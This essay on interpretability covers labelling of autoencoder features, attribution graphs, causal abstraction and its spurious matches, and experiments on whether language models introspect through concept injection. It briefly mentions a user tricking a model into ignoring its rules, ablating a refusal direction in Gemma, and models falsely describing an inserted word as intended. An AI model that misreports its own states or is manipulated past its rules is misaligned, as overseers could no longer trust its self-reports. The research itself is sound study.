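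The directions are initially unlabeled. To label one, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o mini to describe what those texts had in common. They then gave this label to another copy of GPT-4o mini, along with 100 texts, half of which activated the direction, and asked it to guess which ones did. The label's score is the share of guesses that were correct.

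Lindsey and colleagues computed their attribution graphs, which use labelled features, from a replacement model that approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they fixed the replacement model's attention patterns to those of the original and added corrections wherever its activations differed from the original's. They then kept the most influential features and drew arrows between them. The corrections appear in the graph as unlabelled nodes.

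Researchers can also start from the other end, by writing down a short algorithm and testing whether the network implements it.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher thinks that it adds *a* and *b* first. Her algorithm has one intermediate variable, *S* = *a* + *b*, and outputs *S* + *c*. The network has two hidden units, *p* and *q*, and outputs *p* + *q*. She doesn't yet know that *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = *c*.

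The network's correct answers can't confirm that it follows her algorithm, because a network that added *b* and *c* first would give the same answers. So she performs an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a source input, (10, 20, 5), and records the value of *p*. Then she runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but sets *p* to the recorded value. In the algorithm, she replaces the base value of *S* with its source value, 30, and gets 30 + 3 = 33. The network also outputs 33. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, *p* has the same causal role in the network as *S* has in the algorithm.

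The rival algorithm fails this test. Its intermediate variable, *b* + *c*, is 25 on the source, so after the swap it outputs 1 + 25 = 26. Copying *p* gives 33, copying *q* gives 8, and copying both gives 35, so no choice of units gives 26.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping between them makes interventions on one match interventions on the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

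τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎).

*L* is the low-level system, here the network, and *H* is the high-level algorithm. *L*ᵢ is the network after an intervention *i*, ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The researcher must get the same result whether she intervenes on the network and translates the resulting state with τ, or translates the intervention with ω and performs it on the algorithm.

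The translation can leave things out. In one of their examples, one unit is active when only the first of two inputs is 1, and another when only the second is. The algorithm replaces both units with a single variable that records whether the inputs are equal.

Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation. One can also read it as a structural account of explanation, although they don't present it that way. On this reading, an algorithm represents a network because causal relations among its variables mirror causal relations among the network's states. Several network states may correspond to the same value of a variable, so the mapping is closer to a homomorphism than to an isomorphism. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) suggests that sparse autoencoders can also be seen as a search for a causal abstraction,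 so the same account may cover the dictionaries they learn.

The causal requirement seems to help with Newman's objection that some matching relation is always available, because people can't normally use an arbitrary list of pairs to predict what will happen when they change a state. But critics raised a similar objection to Hilary Putnam's 1960s proposal that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's transitions follow those of the computation. They argued that such mappings are far too easy to find.

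### A map that fits an untrained model

Networks seldom keep each variable in its own unit, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers. They replace some of the base input's numbers with the source input's, then convert the result back into an activation. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make these replacements have the effects that the algorithm implies. Researchers score the map by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements on held-out examples after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

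Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible function can serve as the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Roughly, because each activation still identifies its input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and select an activation that makes the network produce the same output. A network can therefore match an algorithm without containing anything like its steps. The result is much like Newman's, with causal relations in place of structural ones.

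In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also found matches in networks that couldn't perform the task. One task uses texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with something like "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the text named the giver first or second. With a flexible map, they reached 100 percent accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights.

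A random model cannot solve the task, so the map must have supplied the solution, much as a probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to find. The map's accuracy was low when the test texts contained names that were not in its training data, as we would expect if it had learned facts about particular names.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. But some networks may store information non-linearly, where a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear.

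Even a linear map can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't follow. Suppose a second network for adding three numbers has the hidden units *r* = *a* + *b* + *c* and *s* = *a* + *b* − *c*, and outputs *r*. It adds all three numbers in one step, and *s* has no outgoing connection. But a linear map can recover *a* + *b* as half of *r* + *s*, and *c* as half of *r* − *s*. The source input makes *r* 35 and *s* 25, which gives 30 for *a* + *b*. The base input makes *r* 6 and *s* 0, which gives 3 for *c*. Converting 30 and 3 back into hidden units makes *r* 33, so the network outputs 33, as the first researcher's algorithm would.

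Deleting *s* wouldn't change any of the network's answers, but the match would disappear, because *r* alone doesn't determine *a* + *b*. A unit that doesn't affect the output can hardly make it true that the network adds two of the numbers first. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example with logic gates, in which a circuit that computes its answer from all four inputs at once translates exactly into one that combines two intermediate answers.

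Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how the same thing could happen in a language model. They imagine a model with an idle unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is "man" or "woman", and a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can connect the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes the verb from singular to plural, as if the model followed a grammatical rule that English doesn't have. When they trained linear maps on real models, they found spurious matches of this kind in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

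Other restrictions limit what the map can do to the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen an activation. A stricter rule gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains why something like this is needed: agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where in the network each variable is. The rule excludes the second adding network, in which neither unit holds *a* + *b*. But it also excludes any network that spreads a variable over units that it also uses for other things, and many researchers think large models do this all the time.

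### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way. For instance, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two input pairs that give 1.

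The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search it exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with their activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

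The number of interpreted circuits grew quickly with network size, to a median of 910,000 in networks with five units in each hidden layer. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left many explanations. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the problem may persist in larger ones. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

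Researchers often accept several explanations of one system. A biologist can describe an animal by its organs or its cells, and Williams and colleagues argue that descriptions of a network at different levels can likewise complement one another. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level and the purpose fixed, and some of their explanations still conflict. They assign different gates to the same unit or place the same gate in different units.

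Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need only help people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This is a good reply if every explanation in the set has the same implications for every intervention. If they imply changing different units, someone who wants to repair the network needs to know which is right. For those who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards. For example, an explanation might have to account for all the network's states, with causal evidence that it is safe to ignore whatever it leaves out. They don't think preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, and in their experiments it didn't single out one explanation.

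### Good labels for random networks

Dictionaries and labels have similar problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each label, the same model read texts with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those words activated the feature.

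In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so not everything passes the test.

The labels for the random copies may still have been accurate. A random network tends to give the same word a similar activation each time, so it may have a direction that is active only for "the". Heap and colleagues note that the autoencoder may then be faithfully interpreting a very simple computation. The random copies' features tended to respond to only one or a few words, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. A label can therefore describe a feature accurately without being evidence that the network learned anything.

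Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, they kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels for this dictionary scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. It also did as well as the ordinary one (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of editing facts, in which researchers try to change, for example, the country that a model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns to Parisians.

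This comparison is a little less damaging than it looks, because these dictionaries could still learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it. Dictionaries whose directions could not move at all did worse. In one type of autoencoder, they accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 percent for ordinarily trained dictionaries.

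A second experiment is harder to answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. So a dictionary can reproduce activations fairly well even if most of its entries are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

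### What an attribution graph imputes to a model

Frigg and Nguyen developed DEKI for things like hydraulic machines. Lindsey and colleagues don't mention it, but its four conditions are easy to apply to the graph for the Dallas prompt.

The graph denotes Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing of that one prompt. The researchers computed its arrows from the replacement model, so they could have used it as a diagram of that model instead. It would then have been more accurate but much less interesting.

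The graph consists of boxes and arrows, and the researchers interpret each arrow as the influence of one group of features on another. Under this interpretation, the graph exemplifies having both a path from Dallas to "Austin" through Texas and a path that skips Texas. The graph also has a typeface, but doesn't exemplify it. It also doesn't exemplify anything about why the model's attention heads attend where they do, because the researchers copied the attention patterns without explaining them.

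The key converts facts about the replacement model into claims about the original. Suppose the Texas features contribute 2 points to the score for "Austin" in the replacement model. A key that left this number unchanged would imply that suppressing the Texas features in the original lowers the score by 2. That inference is risky because the original may have a backup route that the replacement model lacks. A more cautious key keeps only the direction of the effect, so suppressing the Texas features should make "Austin" less likely. The interventions on Claude support the more cautious key, but they are only weak evidence about the exact size of each influence.

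The researchers then impute to Claude the property of reaching "Austin" partly through a state that stands for Texas. This is a claim about both causes and content. Replacing the label "Texas" with a serial number would not change what the arrows show about which features affect which others, so a researcher could confirm every arrow and still be wrong about what the features represent. Egan would presumably count the arrows as part of the theory and the label as a gloss.

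### Texts as samples

To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at samples, the 15 texts that activate it most strongly, and tries to work out which property the feature responds to. The texts work rather like paint cards, although this comparison doesn't come from Goodman or from the researchers who write labels. Someone who didn't know which property of a paint card mattered could buy the wrong paint. Similarly, any 15 texts have many properties in common, and the labeller may pick the wrong one.

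Suppose a feature responds to the word "shall" in contracts. Its top 15 texts are all contracts, so the labeller writes "legal contracts". The test uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. The first 50 are all contracts, so a judge who relies on the label gets them right. If only one of the random texts is a contract, the judge gets the other 49 right, and the label scores 99 percent. To expose the mistake, the researchers would need contracts without "shall", for the same reason that Räz wanted pictures of aeroplanes without horizontal bars.

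The strongest examples can also be unusual. A feature may respond strongly to contracts and weakly to all formal writing, in which case the top 15 texts may all be contracts, and a label based on them would miss the weaker response. Korznikov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing their labels on texts that activated the feature at varying strengths, though they wrote the labels from the strongest examples.

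### Predicting new interventions

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord don't discuss neural networks either. If we apply their requirement of justified consequences to explanations of networks, the most useful consequences are predictions about interventions that weren't used to produce the explanation. Geiger and colleagues similarly recommend studying mappings and representation together with generalisation and prediction.

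By this standard, the failure of Sutter and colleagues' map on new names matters a great deal, because someone who believed the explanation would have expected the map to work for any pair of people. The match with untrained models is also what Khalifa, Millson and Risjord call a defeater. If a method matches an algorithm to a model whether or not the model has learned anything, a match gives no reason to think that the model uses the algorithm. Researchers can look for this defeater by repeating their analysis on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

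The same standard could rule out some explanations in the XOR case. Suppose two explanations assign different gates to a unit, and someone sets the unit to a value that neither explanation was fitted to. If the explanations imply different outputs, the experiment can eliminate at least one of them. If they imply the same output for every possible intervention, an inferentialist has no reason to prefer either.

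Intervening on a model is an excellent way to find out whether an explanation of it is accurate. Passing such a test works less well as a condition for representing the model at all, because an explanation can represent something and still be wrong about it, as the steady-state model is wrong about the universe. The Dallas graph was about Claude before anyone performed an intervention, and if the interventions had not had the predicted effects, the researchers would have learned that the graph was wrong about Claude.

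### Wrong, or about nothing

Suppose an engineer draws a diagram of the robot on its track and includes a sensor that detects stations directly. The robot has no such sensor, so the diagram misrepresents it. If she had drawn a robot that nobody ever built, her diagram would have no target to misrepresent.

Most bad explanations of networks are like the first diagram. When a researcher fits the algorithm about Juana and Kristi to an untrained model, she is making a claim about a model that exists. On DEKI, her explanation represents the model and is false. Causal abstraction without limits on the map would make the explanation accurate, which is a strong reason to reject that version of the structural account. On Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's view, her explanation would represent nothing if it has no justified consequences, but then it would be hard to say what she got wrong.

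An explanation of a real network can include labels that refer to nothing. Whether a label refers to something depends on what the researcher means by it. For example, Leask and colleagues broke down a feature for Einstein into smaller features. If "the Einstein feature" means a certain direction in the activations, it refers to something, because that direction exists whether or not the network uses it. If it means the unit that the network itself uses for Einstein, there may be no such unit. A researcher can avoid this risk by using the label only for the direction and treating the claim that the network uses it as a separate hypothesis, which an intervention could show to be false.

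## When does a model represent its own internal states?

Suppose someone fits the robot with a printer, and after a run to station 7 the printer produces the sentence "My dial reads 7". The sentence is about the dial, not the track, so it is still true on the day of the grease, when the robot stops at station 6. But its truth doesn't show that the printer is connected to the dial, because a printer that produced the same sentence after every run would also be right this time. We could test the connection by turning the dial to 3 and seeing whether the printed number changes.

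Language models' descriptions of themselves raise the same problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to. A model may also infer things about itself from its earlier replies, such as that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules if those replies are unusual, but anyone else who read them could infer the same.

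### A causal link to the state

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to that state or mechanism. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They think the model was imitating the way people describe their own writing.

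Their second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The model gives each candidate word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If one of two candidates scores 2 points more than the other, its probability is 98 percent at a temperature of 0.5 but only 79 percent at 1.5.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "high". Its answers weren't always right, but Comșa and Shanahan count the correct ones as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer.

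Siyuan Song and colleagues object that another model could have read the sentence and given the same answer. On their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method that uses no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Their objection is a good reason not to call the temperature answer introspection, but it doesn't show that the answer fails to represent the temperature. A doctor who reads an X-ray of her own hand learns about her hand, even though a colleague could have read it just as well.

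Lindsey prefers Song's definition to Comșa and Shanahan's, and proposes four criteria of his own:

1. **Accuracy:** the model describes its internal state correctly.
2. **Grounding:** the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. **Internality:** this influence doesn't pass through the model's own output.
4. **Metacognitive representation:** the model has an internal state about the state it describes, and doesn't simply turn the described state into words.

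The temperature answer fails the third criterion. To explain the fourth, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to write "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" in response to the question, and then write "love" only because of the stimulation. It could do this without internally registering that it was in an unusual state.

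### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested self-reports by changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports changed too. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*(bread),

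where α is the strength of the injection. He had told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and he asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

He repeated this with 50 randomly chosen words. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed that there was an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to make the claim before mentioning the concept, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network.

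Anthropic's publicly released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. A model that makes false claims 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 100 trials, so the rate is low but may not be zero. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose right answer was no. Opus 4.1 didn't answer yes more often than it did without the injection, so the vectors don't seem to make it agree with everything.

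The model failed most of the time. For example, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied in one reply that there was an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the vector for that word into the activations before the word appeared, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect.

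The second answer depends on the model's earlier activations, but it is false, because Lindsey chose the word. It seems to be a misrepresentation. So accuracy is a sensible condition for successful introspection, but it can't be a condition for representing an internal state.

### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer for each, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected thought in 53.9 percent of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent. Neither model did so in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9 percent of trials for Qwen and 12.9 percent for Llama.

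When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" about three quarters of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it at least somewhat, such as "cake" for "bread", but Lederman and Mahowald found no such resemblance. They conclude that the models detect that something is abnormal without detecting what it is. They think that models sometimes name the right concept because the injected vector also makes them more likely to write about it.

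Other experiments support this. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen's replies reported an injected thought about as often as before, but with injections at later layers they mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the replies, while correct ones often came later, perhaps because the injected vector took time to override the default guess.

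Some of the claims to detect a thought may not be genuine either. At many layers, an injection made the models as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. Even at one of the settings that passed this test, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thought more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, so the effect seems real but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

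Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found features in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, which they call gates, that make the model answer no by default when asked whether it detects an injected concept. Injecting a concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates. These earlier features differ between concepts but act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

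The model's earlier layers can also detect something that its answer doesn't report. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false claims rose only from 0 to 7.3 percent. The early features and the written answer are different vehicles, so the features might represent that something is abnormal even when the answer is that nothing is.

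The early features may not be about the model's own state. Injected vectors never occurred during training, so on a theory like Shea's these features can't have the function of detecting injections. Their function might be to detect activity that doesn't fit the context. But such activity normally comes from unusual text, so perhaps they represent the text as odd. This is the distance problem again, with the activations as the nearer candidate and the text as the more distant one.

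One of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments is some evidence against the second reading. They replaced the model's "Ok", earlier in the conversation, with an out-of-place word such as "Bread". When they did this without an injection, neither model ever claimed to have detected a thought. So odd text alone was not enough to produce that claim, at least when the question was about injected thoughts.

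### States that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic looked for internal states that a model is able to report. They measured how a small change to the activation *h* at one layer affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

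*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*.

They used this to calculate a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out states the model could put into words in many contexts, whether or not it does so in the current one. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

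Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result is partly guaranteed by the method, because they had defined the directions by their effects on output.

A further test avoids some of this circularity. The researchers made concept vectors much as Lindsey had, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one item for another, the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

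The model also uses these states in reasoning that it doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its activations, it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time.

Other states affect the model's output without entering the J-space. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, number words didn't appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use a character count to break lines without having the count in a form it can report.

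The experiments show that the model can report and reason with some of its states, but most of those states are about things like spiders and sports. To answer "8", the model has to represent a spider, but it doesn't have to represent that it is doing so. Putting such a state into words is not enough to count as introspection under Lindsey's fourth criterion.

The results also don't settle whether the model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They distinguish this availability from subjective experience and take no position on how the two are related. Suppressing the most active J-space directions made the models describe both their own experiences and other people's in more detached, mechanical language, so the effect isn't evidence that the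 models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which repeats a small example on an open model, also concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Thoughts that quote themselves

Papineau compares thoughts about one's own experiences to quotation, which is close to Lehrer's idea of using a sensation as a sample. The sentence "'Bread' has five letters" refers to a word by containing it. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau suggested that a thought can likewise refer to an experience by containing it, or a copy of it in imagination. This would explain why it is hard to be mistaken about which experience such a thought is about.

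When researchers inject the state for "bread" throughout a reply, that state is at least present while the model describes it. But the state might simply make the model more likely to write "bread", without the model referring to the state. To apply Papineau's account, researchers would have to find something in the model that uses the state to refer to that same state, much as we refer to a word by putting it in quotation marks.

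### Different verdicts on the same reply

Suppose researchers inject the concept "bread" into a model, and the model replies that it detects an injected thought about apples. The accounts differ on this reply, and on Gemini's answer that its temperature was low.

| Account | What it requires | "A thought about apples" | "Low" temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The report varies with the state | Represents that something is abnormal, but not the concept | Represents the temperature |
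| Structure | Relations among reports mirror relations among states | No, because wrong guesses don't resemble the concept | Barely, with only two possible answers |
| Sample | The state, or a copy of it, is part of the thought about it | No evidence of this | No |
| Inference | People can draw correct conclusions about later processing | Partly, since the activity is abnormal but not about apples | Yes |

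On a tracking account, whether a model represents its own internal states depends on how often its reports are right. Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and a model reports 20 percent of these injections and never reports one that didn't happen. A yes then raises the probability of an injection from 50 to 100 percent, but a no lowers it only to 44 percent, so the model's denials carry very little information.

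On a tracking account, the word "apples" is best understood as a wrong guess about something the model has detected. Someone who hears a crash in the kitchen and blames the cat is still talking about the crash, even if the dog caused it. This reading is harder to defend on a structural account, because a yes-or-no answer shares hardly any structure with the state it reports. Macar and colleagues found that their early features respond more strongly to stronger injections, so there is some structure inside the model, but the yes-or-no answer discards it.

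The reply about the calm ocean is a problem for the inferential account. A researcher could correctly infer from it that someone had injected "ocean" and that the model is likely to mention the sea again. If supporting correct inferences were enough for representation, the reply would represent the injected thought even though it denies that there was one. It seems better to treat the mention of the ocean as a symptom of the injection, the way a cough is a symptom of a cold.

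Researchers could test the structural account more directly by injecting two concepts at different points in a text, say "bread" and then "lightning", and asking the model which came first. An impulse to write both words wouldn't be enough for the model to identify their order. If it answered correctly whichever came first, but not when both were injected at once, its reports would reflect a relation between its states as well as their presence.
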